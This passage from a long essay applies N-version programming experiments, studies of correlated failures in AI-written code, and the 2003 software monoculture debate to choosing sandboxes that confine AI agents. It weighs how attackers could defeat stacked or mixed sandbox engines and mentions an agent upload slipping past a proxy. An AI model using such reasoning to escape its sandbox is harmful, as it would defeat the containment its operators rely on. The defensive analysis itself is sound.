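Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. The faults confined to one program were mostly slips, such as typing the wrong array index. The shared ones tended to be misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Neither mistake came from the specification. Forgetting the 180-degree case made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed on every case where the second did.

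Versions that shared a mistake could still fail on different cases. The cosine error caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but only eight of the cases coincided.

Conversely, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) found apparently different errors that caused failures on the same inputs. Some special cases were hard to handle at several points in the calculation, so programmers could make mistakes at different points that the same input would expose. Eckhardt and Lee's model describes this uneven difficulty across inputs. Such failures are harder to guard against, and Brilliant and her colleagues concluded that minor changes to the development environment would do little to prevent them.

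Bishop describes a second mechanism, error masking, which does not require difficult inputs. Suppose a program's output is true if any of 15 conditions is true. One version calculates the third condition wrongly and another the seventh. If any other condition is true, the output is still true and hides both mistakes. When all the others are false, both mistakes can affect the output. If the correct output is false on one input in 100, two unrelated mistakes like these will appear together about 100 times as often as independence predicts. The launch problem has many such "or" steps, so Bishop suspects it is close to a worst case.

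Something similar could happen with sandboxes. Two engines might have unrelated flaws in how they handle a rarely used system call, both unreachable because a filter blocks the call. If an operator allows the call so that agents can run a debugger, both flaws become reachable at once.

### Objections from the inventors of the method

The sharpest critics were Algirdas Avižienis of UCLA, an originator of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They mainly complained that Knight and Leveson had tested careless student programming rather than N-version programming as UCLA practiced it. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one at a time in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, published around 1990.

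The reply is convincing on quality. The 27 finished versions failed on an average of 0.07% of cases. Versions in an earlier UCLA experiment failed on 27%, though the UCLA test cases may have been deliberately hard. The 27 versions also averaged 1.6 faults each, compared with 1.8 in the later UCLA project that the critics presented as a model.

Joseph objected to the definition of failure. He argued that a majority vote selects a wrong answer only if most versions give a similar wrong answer, so versions that fail in different ways should not count against the method. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce a required answer has also failed. They had also repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results, as critics had suggested, and got the same outcome.

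The critics also cited their own evidence from the later UCLA project, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages and only one identical pair turned up among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that independence must be judged by failures, which a count of faults does not measure, and that nobody had tested the six programs for it. The published test, with 1,000 inputs, was also far too short to reveal dependence. Six versions as dependent as the average Knight–Leveson versions would be expected to produce only about 0.2 joint failures between pairs in such a test, so finding none is almost no evidence of independence.

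The critics also thought that the launch problem was too small to leave programs much room to differ, since its specification was 6 pages long and the UCLA project's was 64. Knight and Leveson regarded both tasks as small, and replied that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which makes programs more alike. The UCLA team even had to forbid extra internal variables, because its recovery scheme copied one version's internal state into another. Sandbox standards raise the same problem, since a specification detailed enough to make engines interchangeable may also push their developers toward the same design.

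Some of the criticism is valid. The experiment covered one small task, perhaps an untypical one, and the programmers were students. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result might not extend to other programs. They doubted that professionals would do much better, noting that a participant with more than ten years' experience and a student with none had written programs with faults that caused coincident failures, but this is only one case. The critics were also right that the development process could change how many faults versions share, as later experiments showed. None of this justifies assuming that versions fail independently, and the results of the next large experiment, in which Kelly himself took part, also contradicted that assumption.

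### Later experiments

The next experiment, sponsored by NASA, began in 1985. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt et al., 1991) evaluated 20 versions of a program that 60 programmers at four universities had developed and certified. The program had to work out which of a navigation unit's eight accelerometers had failed and calculate the craft's acceleration from the rest. Each version went through 75 acceptance cases, 1,196 certification cases and more than 900,000 simulated uses.

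Half of the versions had no detected faults, but Bishop reports that a majority vote of three versions still failed on average about a quarter as often as a single version. Depending on the operating mode, between 60% and 80% of triples never failed, while some of the others were barely better than a single version.

Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, looked for the causes of coincident failures. Five versions mishandled the same situation, in which four of the six consistency checks between the unit's faces failed at once. Walker and Caglayan list 14 pairs of versions whose correlated failures came from a shared misconception, and 17 pairs that failed together although their errors were unrelated. Bishop explains that unrelated errors can cause coincident failures here because any mistake in the failure-detection routine is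 likely to produce a wrong answer when a sensor's status changes.

Using four universities gave the experiment some natural diversity, but Walker and Caglayan found that the different sites did not significantly reduce related errors. This suggests that buying two sandboxes from firms in different countries would not, by itself, do much to reduce the errors they share.

Better control of the process helped more. Bishop describes a flight-control experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell, which followed the stricter method that Avižienis and Lyu advocated. Its coordinators sent every correction of the specification to all teams and checked that each team had acted on it. After a first acceptance test, a majority vote of three versions was on average about 13 times as reliable as a single version. After a second test, 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults. These results support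 the critics, although much of the gain came from better individual programs, which would also have helped a buyer of a single version.

In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) repeated the NASA task 17 years later. In 2002, teams of four undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote 34 programs in C from a corrected specification. Each version had to pass about 1,200 acceptance cases before being tested on another 100,000. Thirty versions never failed in this later testing. The other four failed 4,731 times in total. Two versions failed together on 57 cases, but three never failed on the same case.

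After a correction to the calculation by Cai and colleagues, three versions with a majority vote are on average about 460 times as reliable as one, still a far larger improvement than in the two earlier experiments. The published figure of 900 to 20,000 times is too high because part of the calculation divides the 57 joint failures by the 5,984 possible triples, as if each joint failure affected only one triple. Each pair of versions belongs to 32 triples, and if both versions fail together, they outvote the third version in every one of those triples.

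If the four versions had failed independently, each at its observed rate, the same counts would include about 63 joint failures, slightly more than the 57 observed. The totals are close because large deviations in different pairs happened to cancel. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, against about 8 expected, while versions 22 and 29 never failed together, against about 17 expected. With only four failing programs, the total could easily have been well above or below the prediction. Version 34, which took part in every joint failure, contained answers that its programmers had typed in by hand to pass a particular test.

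Each of these experiments used a few dozen programs for one task. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) used more than 2.5 million programs that people around the world had submitted to an online contest with over 1,500 problems. Van der Meulen ran programs on thousands of inputs per problem and calculated how often a pair would fail undetected, which requires both programs to fail. For reliable programs, adding a second one cut that rate by a factor of about 100 on average. For unreliable programs, failures were close to independent. Choosing the two programs from different languages (C, C++ or Pascal) gave only a small extra gain.

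Those findings are consistent. If two programs each fail on one input in ten, independent failures would make the pair only ten times more reliable than one program, and the actual gain is roughly that. If each fails on one input in 100,000, independent failures would make the pair 100,000 times more reliable, far more than the hundredfold improvement found. Programs that reliable presumably no longer contain the careless mistakes that differ between programmers, but still contain the misunderstandings that programmers share. Contest programs are tiny, and contestants can resubmit until the judge accepts an answer, so the exact figures may not apply to larger software. But the sample is large enough that the benefit of diversity is unlikely to have been peculiar to radar or navigation.

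### Several ordinary versions or one good one

Three versions of a program cost roughly three times as much as one, so the gains described so far don't settle how to spend a fixed budget. Les Hatton argued, as mentioned in the previous section, that the money is still better spent on three versions. He accepted that versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, but he judged that voting improves reliability by more than the difference between ordinary and state-of-the-art software.

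The Knight–Leveson data give him some support, since a majority vote of three versions failed 19 times less often than the average single version. Spending the same money on one version would be better only if tripling its budget made it more than 19 times as reliable, which few managers could promise.

Hatton also claimed that the advantage grows as versions get better, but the evidence from two experiments conflicts. To imitate a better development process, Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst Knight–Leveson versions one at a time. The gain from voting first fell from 19 to 7, then rose unevenly to 92 after 15 removals. The NASA data showed the opposite trend. Voting improved reliability only about twofold in the operating state where single versions were most reliable, failing on about 4 inputs in 100,000, but 64-fold in a state where they failed on 6 in 1,000.

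Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. Their criticism therefore shows only that Hatton's argument shouldn't be extended to very reliable software without measuring the dependence there, not that he was wrong about ordinary software. Van der Meulen's results are another reason for caution, because his pairs moved away from independence as the programs improved. Mature sandbox engines are presumably at the reliable end. Hatton's case for adding a second engine instead of doing more work on the first is strongest when the first is mediocre.

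His comparison also assumes that the company pays for every version. If the second version is an existing engine that other developers maintain, the company pays mainly to configure, monitor and patch it.

### From random inputs to attackers

The experiments all drew their inputs at random, whereas an attacker picks the ones that cause failures. Paul Ammann and Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, mapped the sets of inputs on which some of the launch programs failed. They sampled points 0.2 units apart to see one region, but needed points 0.000001 apart to see another. At those resolutions, every input inside both regions failed. Random tests would almost never land in the smaller region, but its size doesn't protect against an attacker who knows where it is.

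Knight and Leveson's tables allow a rough estimate of how much diversity helps against an attacker who knows every failure that the million cases revealed and can choose any of those inputs. This attacker can beat 21 of the 27 single versions, or 78%. There are 162 ways to stack a Virginia version with an Irvine version, and a single input beats both members in 36 of them, or 22%. Stacking therefore still helps a great deal, but the gain is three- or fourfold, compared with 54-fold against random inputs.

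An attacker who can defeat the two layers one after the other with different inputs, as code inside stacked sandboxes often can, gets through 90 of the 162 pairs (56%). The percentages come from small programs and from failures found by random tests, so they can't be used to estimate rates for real engines, but the order of the three percentages is likely to hold.

The same data are more encouraging for a split fleet. If 27 groups of machines had each run a different version, the most damaging of the million inputs would have hit eight groups, whereas any input that defeated a single shared version would have hit all 27. The drawback, as described in the previous section, is that an attacker willing to settle for any group could have found a vulnerable one, since most versions had some flaw.

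Real engines may be more or less likely to fail together than these programs were. The students' programs shared a specification but no code, whereas two sandboxes on one machine may both depend on the host's kernel, a source of joint failure that the experiments left out. But gVisor and Firecracker handle an agent's system calls by different methods, which makes them more deeply different than any two students' Pascal solutions to the same geometry problem.

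A company couldn't easily run its own version of the test either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that extremely reliable programs fail independently, because the failures are too rare to observe. If two engines have never been seen to fail together, they may be independent, or the test may have been too short, as it was for the six UCLA programs.

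A second engine can still be useful before anyone deploys it. Engineers can run the same tests on two implementations and investigate every difference, without working out the correct answer to each test in advance. Bishop reports that this kind of comparison found 31 of 33 distinct faults in a set of reactor-protection programs, and 18 of 27 in the launch programs, as many as more laborious methods did. Comparison can't find a mistake that makes both versions give the same wrong answer. But a company that standardizes on one sandbox could keep another in its test laboratory, to compare how the two respond when an agent asks for a file it should not have.

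## Experiments with programs written by AI coding agents

AI coding agents now write a lot of new software, and most developers use models from a few companies. A company that buys a second sandbox to avoid the first one's flaws could therefore end up with two products that the same model mostly wrote.

The second product may even be modeled on the first. Cocoanetics' *introducing swiftbash* (2026) describes how a developer, tired of approving an agent's shell commands, had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a bash interpreter in about a day. The developer gave Claude Vercel's just-bash, an existing sandboxed shell for agents, as inspiration.

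Models that never see each other's code may still make the same mistakes, because companies train them on much of the same public code. Knight and Leveson attributed programmers' shared errors to their similar education, and software engineer Martyn Thomas suggests in *N-version programming moves the goal posts* (2026) that language models may have a similar weakness. Three studies from the summer of 2026 measured how often AI-written programs fail together, though none tested a sandbox.

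### The 1986 experiment repeated with agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's original missile-launch specification to five agent products (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). They asked for 69 programs, one from each of 23 models in each of three programming languages. The agents also received 15 worked examples and a function for comparing rounded numbers, but no advice about algorithms. As in the 1986 experiment, each program had to pass 200 random cases before the main test, and 48 did. Of the other 21 attempts, twelve never produced the required program, five crashed at once and four gave a wrong answer.

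Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on one million random cases. Twenty-seven never failed, and the average program failed on 387.44 cases, compared with 702 for the students' programs in 1986. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the cases, while only 115.36 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson's test statistic comes to 29.20, again far above the threshold for rejecting independence.

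The ratio of 429 observed joint failures to the 115 predicted under independence understates the dependence. One program failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, so its failures would often coincide with those of other programs by chance. Without that program, independence would predict only about 31 joint failures, and there would still be 429.

The published counts of matching pairs and failing triples imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases and that two others both failed on the remaining ten. If each of 48 groups in a split fleet ran a different one of these programs, a single input could make 18 groups (38%) fail, compared with 30% in the 1986 experiment.

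### What a change of language or agent achieved

The same 419 cases caused joint failures in all three languages. The last column below is worked out from the published counts.

| Language | Programs tested | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed | Programs that failed on the 419 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18 | 23.97 | 419 | 5 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.91 | 419 | 8 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.70 | 419 | 5 |
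| All | 48 | 115.36 | 429 | 18 |

The Shape of Code reanalyzed the experiment and got somewhat different numbers: 424 joint failures for Python (57 expected under independence), 424 for Rust (6 expected) and 426 for Pascal (6 expected). Neither source explains the discrepancy, but both sets of figures rule out independence by a wide margin.

A buyer who wants two programs that are unlikely to fail on the same case would do better to choose different agents than different languages. Two programs from the same agent had a failing case in common 21% of the time, compared with 12% for two from different agents. Using different languages did not reduce the share, which was 13% for two programs in the same language and 14% for two in different languages.

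Part of that gap comes from Codex, whose 11 tested programs never failed. Among the other four agents, the figures are 28% and 22%. Choosing a good agent therefore mattered more than mixing agents, although each combination ran only once and Codex might not repeat its clean record. The share of an agent's programs that passed the first 200 cases was a poor predictor of later failures. All six of Cursor's programs passed those cases but at least one failed later, while only 11 of Codex's 15 passed.

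### A hard requirement and an ambiguous one

Two of the 15 geometric conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through them is very large, while a circle just wide enough for the two outermost points would contain all three. This mistake accounts for the 419 shared cases.

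Ron and colleagues attribute most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification. That seems overstated, because the circle requirement is difficult but clear. They did find an ambiguity in two other conditions, where a program can measure an angle on the inside or the outside of a corner. Close to a threshold, rounding can make the two methods give opposite answers. One Gemini model used the outside angle and the reference program used the inside one, so the experiment counted a defensible reading as a failure.

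That ambiguity caused at most ten of the 429 joint failures, so clearer wording would have prevented few of them. A handful of tests aimed at the circle condition would have caught nearly all. No case caused more than 18 of the 48 programs to fail, so developers could also have found the faulty programs by comparing all 48 outputs, without a reference program.

### How much voting helped

Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and took the majority output of each. The average triple failed on 130.99 cases, about a third as many as the average single program, and 11,844 triples never failed. The researchers call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

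Diversity doesn't explain why most of those 11,844 triples never failed. If two programs in a triple never fail, they always outvote the third. Because 27 programs never failed, 10,296 triples were certain to be perfect. Of the other 7,000, only 1,548 (22%) never failed, and these are the triples in which combining different faulty programs helped. If no two programs had ever failed on the same case, all 7,000 would have been perfect. A program picked at random had a 56% chance of being perfect, and a vote among three randomly picked programs raised that to 68%.

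Much of the fall in average failures also comes from a single program, which failed 10,469 times but was nearly always outvoted by the other two programs in a triple. Without that program, voting would cut average failures by less than a third, from about 173 for single programs to 123 for triples, compared with a nineteenfold cut in the 1986 experiment.

Stacking helped more than voting, as it had with the students' programs. A stacked pair would have failed on about 57 cases per million, roughly a seventh of the single-program average, whereas the reduction in 1986 was 54-fold. An attacker who knew every failing case could have beaten 44% of the single programs. The same attacker could have beaten 14% of pairs using a single input, and 19% by attacking the members one after the other. All three figures are lower than for the students' programs, mainly because so many of the agents' programs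 had no detected failures.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

The circle mistake could be peculiar to one small task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models attempted each problem five times in each of five languages under each of three prompting strategies: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. This produced about 200,000 programs. The researchers discarded the 41% that failed a basic screening and tested the rest on ordinary inputs and on edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows.

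They count a program or a vote as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. By this measure single programs averaged 0.88, votes among three averaged 0.90 and votes among five 0.91. To judge whether 0.03 is a lot, Nogueira and colleagues divide the gain that voting achieved by the gain that independent failures would have allowed:

realized gain = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single)

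R_single is the average reliability of the group's members, R_vote is the reliability of their majority vote, and R_independent is the vote's reliability if each member kept its failure rate but failed on random tests. The researchers sum the numerator and the denominator separately over many groups before dividing, because the ratio for a single group can be erratic.

Suppose program A passes all ten tests for a problem, while B and C each fail one. One of the three programs is fully correct, so R_single is 0.33. The majority vote fails a test only if B and C both fail it. If their failures were independent, the chance of this would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 on each test, so the vote would pass all ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The possible gain is therefore 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57. Over many such groups, a realized gain of 0.43 (43% of the possible gain) would mean that B and C fail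 the same test about 42% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

The actual result was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five. Independent failures would have raised reliability from 0.88 to roughly 0.95, and voting got less than halfway there. The fraction depended mostly on which model wrote the versions:

| Choice | Three versions, all the same | Three versions, mixed | Five versions, all the same | Five versions, mixed |
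|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The averages combine very different results from different models. Groups that combined OpenAI's GPT-OSS with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.69 with five. One pairing of weak models did worse with five versions than its members did alone. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so asking an agent for an unusual solution is a poor substitute for using a different agent.

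No mixed group beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98, while the best pairing reached 0.97. Anyone considering a majority vote therefore has a strong reason to find the best model first. This result matters less for stacked layers, where weak programs can't outvote a good one.

The results for edge cases are more relevant to security, since attackers look for unusual inputs. Joint failures averaged 2.04 standard deviations above the level expected if programs failed independently on ordinary tests, and 3.39 above it on edge cases. The advantage of using a different model was also roughly twice as large on edge cases. The 0.88 figure may not reflect these harder tests, because only about 68% of the programs that passed screening were correct on every test.

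Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, about connected values on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. Two sandboxes could likewise fail on different attacks for the same reason, and an attacker who understood the reason could adapt an exploit for one to the other. Differences in source code are also a poor guide to whether programs share a fault. Programs from different models looked less alike than programs from a single model, but the added differences were mostly superficial.

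The evidence conflicts on whether better models will fail more independently of one another. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their sample failed in more distinctive ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which measured how often models give the same wrong answer, found that larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. The two studies measure different things, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models of the time. A buyer can't assume that two leading models from rival companies will make different mistakes.

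### Pairing programs by people with programs by AI

*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) studied stacked pairs of programs, using programs from 14 models and about 19,000 contest entries that people had written before AI coding tools were common. In most comparisons, a human-written program paired with an AI-written one did best. On one of the three problems, when single programs failed about once in 100,000 cases, two human-written programs were 212 times as reliable as one, two AI-written programs 119 times, and a mixed pair 407 times. On another problem, some mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent, a possibility that Littlewood and Miller had described in theory.

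That other problem takes two whole numbers and asks for a calculation over the range between them. People's programs failed about 43% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases, while those from commercial models failed about 2.5% of the time. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 cases, so many people presumably assumed that the smaller number comes first. The models may have avoided this mistake because contest problems of this kind have been online for years, with solutions and discussions, but an agent that writes a new sandbox will face pitfalls that nobody has discussed yet.

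On the third problem, the AI-written programs were the weaker ones. Of the programs that got at least one test case right, 74% of the human-written ones were perfect, compared with 12% of those from commercial models. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models misjudged the exact output format. Models from different companies failed across nearly all the test cases, on a task that most of the people got right. A fleet divided among several AI-written sandboxes could share a weakness of this kind even if every vendor used a different model.

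Almeida and colleagues also found larger benefits from mixing languages than the other two studies did. On the number-range problem, pairing an AI-written C++ program with an AI-written Java program was 44,378 times as reliable as using one program, compared with 4,790 times for two AI-written programs drawn from the whole pool. Almeida and colleagues warn that these groups are so reliable that a single remaining fault can dominate the result. Changing languages can remove mistakes that the original language makes easy, such as memory errors in C, but it can't correct a programmer's misunderstanding of which circle to calculate.

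### Commissioning a second sandbox

A buyer who wants a second sandbox to fail on different attacks should therefore ask which models wrote the code before asking about the programming language. A different model is worth paying for, a different language may help a little, and a different prompt is hardly worth the effort. The results of Almeida and colleagues also suggest pairing an AI-written sandbox with a human-written one. That may be difficult, since the maintainers of older engines can use coding agents too, and each AI-written patch they accept makes the authorship of the two products a little more similar.

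Who wrote the tests probably matters too, because a model that misses a case when writing a program may miss it again when writing or reviewing the tests. None of the three studies measured this, but a buyer can reduce the risk by having people, or at least a different model, design the attacks used to test a new sandbox.

None of these choices changes the specification. In each experiment, every author worked from the same specification, so a requirement that was difficult for one was often difficult for others. Errors in the specification are worse, because every correct program reproduces them. The experiments could not detect such errors, since the researchers judged each program by whether it met the specification. For example, if a specification requires a sandbox's proxy to allow all traffic to a permitted domain, two proxies written by different models in different languages could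 both follow it perfectly, and both would allow the upload in the Cowork attack. The upload would be blocked only if one of the proxies had a stricter requirement.

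## The software monoculture debate

In 2003, security specialists began to argue publicly about whether most of the world's computers should run the same software. Microsoft Windows had more than 90% of the personal computer market, and worms (malicious programs that copy themselves between machines) were spreading among Windows computers. That August, a worm named Blaster exploited a flaw in Windows and infected more than 1.4 million systems in less than a month, according to *Risks of Monoculture*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*.

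A month later, *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) urged governments to end the Windows monoculture. Dan Geer, the lead author, was chief technology officer of the security company @stake, and his six co-authors included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. They wrote about operating systems, but most of their argument applies to any program that nearly everyone uses, including a sandbox engine.

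### The case against Windows

Their argument has five premises:

1. Computers that run the same software have the same flaws, so an attack that works on one works on nearly all of them.
2. A worm turns each victim into a new attacker, so a shared flaw can cause what Geer and colleagues call cascade failure.
3. Complex software has more flaws, and Windows was more complex than its rivals.
4. Patches arrive too late for many machines. Ordinary users often don't know how to install them, and operators of critical systems dare not install them untested. The patch that would have stopped the Slammer worm was six months old when Slammer struck.
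5. Spare machines protect against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that works on the spares too.

Critics of software monoculture concluded that a dominant operating system puts a whole society at risk, and that only a mixture of systems can limit the damage.

The third premise has the weakest support. Geer and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's operating systems had four to six times as much code as competing ones, assumed that complexity grows with the square of code size, and inferred, without counting any flaws, that Microsoft's systems had 15 to 35 times as many. By the same rule, QEMU, which has 28 times as much code as Firecracker, would have nearly 800 times as many flaws, which is hard to believe.

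Critics noticed that this premise was about Microsoft rather than about monocultures. The Register, a technology news site, objected that a universal product need not cause cascade failures if it is well designed, and the journalist Jon Udell agreed in *Monoculture on the Potomac*. Seven years later, Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) added that much of the original argument assumed that Microsoft neglected security, which the company had since begun to take seriously. Better design makes flaws rarer, but it doesn't reduce the number of machines that each remaining flaw exposes, so this objection doesn't refute the first premise.

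The second premise applies less directly to agent sandboxes. Slammer could spread because infected machines could contact other vulnerable ones. A sandbox with strict egress rules blocks most such contact, so an attack on a common engine might not spread by itself. But agents on thousands of machines may install the same software package or read the same web page, and an attacker who poisoned that one source could attack all of them without any machine infecting another.

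### Remedies, and who paid for the report

Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. They also wanted Microsoft to publish the specifications of its main interfaces and to offer its Office programs on Linux and the Mac with equivalent features, so that customers could switch from Windows. They opposed splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, because that would leave two monopolies instead of one.

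These remedies would diversify the software but standardize the interfaces between programs. Bill Sommerfeld (2003), a software engineer, gave a reason for this division a week later in a mailing-list message titled *Monoculture*. He argued that most exploitable flaws come from mistakes in implementing a protocol rather than from the protocol itself, and that developers who must support many protocols have less time to implement each one well. Applied to sandboxes, his argument favors several engines behind one common interface, such as the OCI specification.

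The report's publisher, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), had an interest in its conclusions. The CCIA's members included many of Microsoft's main competitors, as Tech Monitor noted, and it had backed the antitrust case against the company. The day after the launch, @stake, which had Microsoft as a major client, announced that Geer no longer worked there. Microsoft denied applying any pressure, according to an Associated Press story in CRN's *Security Guru*. An unnamed @stake official told *Computerworld* that the company had fired Geer out of respect for clients, not because of the report's content (quoted on a security mailing list by Stormwalker, 2003, *More on Dan Geer*). In the same *Computerworld* article, @stake's research director accepted the report's basic premise but called the report one-sided.

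The CCIA's stake in the debate is a good reason to distrust the estimate of 15 to 35 times as many flaws, but not the claim that identical computers share vulnerabilities, which hardly anyone disputed.

### The costs of running several systems

Dave Aucsmith, who worked on security at Microsoft, replied in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* with *Monocultures are hard to find in practice* (2003). He questioned what "essentially the same software" means, given the many versions and configurations in use, and what counts as a cascading failure. Schneier later accepted much of this objection in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He recalled that the Storm worm had infected between 1 and 10 million computers out of more than a billion possible victims. The rest had different patches, firewalls or antivirus programs, among other things.

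Sandboxes probably have less of that accidental variety. A hosted service can start every session with the same engine version and settings, whereas two home computers in 2003 rarely matched. Even with that variety, 1% of a billion computers was still 10 million victims for Storm.

Aucsmith's other objection was that diversity costs more. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), an exchange between the two men, he argued that organizations standardize to save money on buying, running and maintaining computers, and that many would have to redevelop their in-house applications for each extra platform. He added that airlines do not guard against a design defect grounding one type of aircraft by flying as many types as possible.

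Continental Airlines considered diversifying its software after Slammer disrupted its operations in 2003, according to Andre Gold, its director of information security, in eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). It kept Windows because it would have needed specialist staff for each additional system. The industry analysts at RedMonk argued in *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) that a second system also adds security work, because a company has to watch for flaws in both. They said a company could instead reduce the risk of a mass failure by improving its patching and configuration.

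These are good reasons for a single company to standardize, but they don't show that everyone should choose the same product. If a defect grounds one airline's only type of aircraft, passengers can still fly with airlines that use another type. *Risks of Monoculture* describes this as a tragedy of the commons, in which the internet would benefit from more variety but each buyer has reasons to choose the most popular product.

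Crispin Cowan, chief scientist of the security company Immunix, thought diversity was not worth the effort even for protecting one resource. In *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness* (2003), he argued that two different systems take less than twice as much effort to defeat as one, because they share some mistakes, but more than twice as much effort to run, because they also have to work together. He offered no measurements, though the programming experiments support his claim about shared mistakes.

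### Schneier's reconsideration

By 2010 Schneier still considered monocultures dangerous but no longer thought diversity was the best use of money. He wrote that one operating system "locked down by experts" is far safer than two configured by less expert administrators. He also argued that two systems are little better than one, since South America's potato crops are protected by having hundreds of varieties. Worse, he thought, an attacker could enter a mixed network through its weakest system.

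Others had already argued that real diversity would require more operating systems than was practical. Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, told the Associated Press that adding Linux would create only a "duoculture", and that real diversity would require thousands of operating systems, which nobody could make work together. Bradner (2004) called the warnings about monoculture "accurate but irrelevant". Bradner accepted that with ten unrelated systems, a flaw in one would endanger only about a tenth of an organization, but could not think of more than three realistic candidates.

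"Two is little better than one" is right if the aim is to make attacks unprofitable, because a capable attacker can study two systems. A second design helps much more if the aim is to avoid losing everything at once. If harm grows with the square of the number of sandboxes breached, as in the earlier model, splitting a fleet between two equally risky, independent designs would roughly halve the expected loss.

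Schneier's warning about the weakest system applies when a breach of one machine compromises the rest, but not when the machines are isolated from one another.

A monoculture can also help with defense, because what one user learns applies to all the others. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that identical copies of a program on many machines monitor themselves for flaws and attacks and alert the other copies when they find one. A sandbox vendor could do the same across its customers and send them all one tested fix. But a vendor can also distribute a faulty update this way, as the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024.

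### The comparison with crops

Both sides borrowed from biology. Schneier cited the Irish potato famine of 1845–49, in which one rot destroyed genetically identical plants. Geer, who has a doctorate in biostatistics, argued in the exchange with Aucsmith that farmers can sustain a monoculture only with ever more fertilizer, pesticide and surveillance. In computing, Geer wrote, the labor of system administrators is the hidden subsidy that sustains the monoculture.

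A disease and a computer worm both spread fastest when every potential host is susceptible, and mixing in resistant hosts slows them down. The comparison with agriculture also holds for threats that diversity doesn't stop. The security consultant Marcus Ranum pointed out that a farmer without a fence can plant three strains of corn and still lose all three to deer. Similarly, using a different sandbox engine doesn't protect a system if the sandbox gives an agent the administrator's password.

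Aucsmith used biology to argue against Geer. Organisms vary in their defenses, he noted, but share much of their underlying chemistry, such as the Krebs cycle, by which cells get energy from food. By analogy, computers could keep standard interfaces and vary their firewalls and antivirus software. The analogy allows this, but it leaves unclear whether a sandbox engine is more like an immune system or the Krebs cycle, because an engine is both a defense and the platform on which everything else runs.

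The comparison with biology does not hold when there is a deliberate attacker. Unlike the potato rot in Ireland, a criminal can choose to attack the most popular engine because it offers the most victims. *Risks of Monoculture* concludes that the case for diversity may therefore be stronger in computing than in biology. A rare engine gets some protection from being a less rewarding target, but it would lose that protection if many people adopted it.

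The case for diversity is also weaker for software than for crops, because an attacker can plan to defeat several varieties at once, while a fungus has to wait for useful mutations. The Nimda worm could spread through any of five separate vulnerabilities, and an attacker could similarly package an exploit for gVisor with one for Firecracker.

Charney also observed that people can disconnect and restart a computer, which they can't do with an organism. Engineers can fix a flaw in every copy of a program, while a farmer can't quickly make a field of potatoes resistant to disease. This helps only if the fixes reach users quickly, and Slammer had shown that they often did not.

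Finally, the biological argument concerns the survival of a species, which can outlast the death of most of its members. A hospital whose sandbox leaks patients' records gains nothing from the survival of other hospitals. The argument therefore suits a government that wants some essential services to keep running, but it is a poor fit for a company that must avoid even a single leak.

### Attacks on configuration, technology and trust

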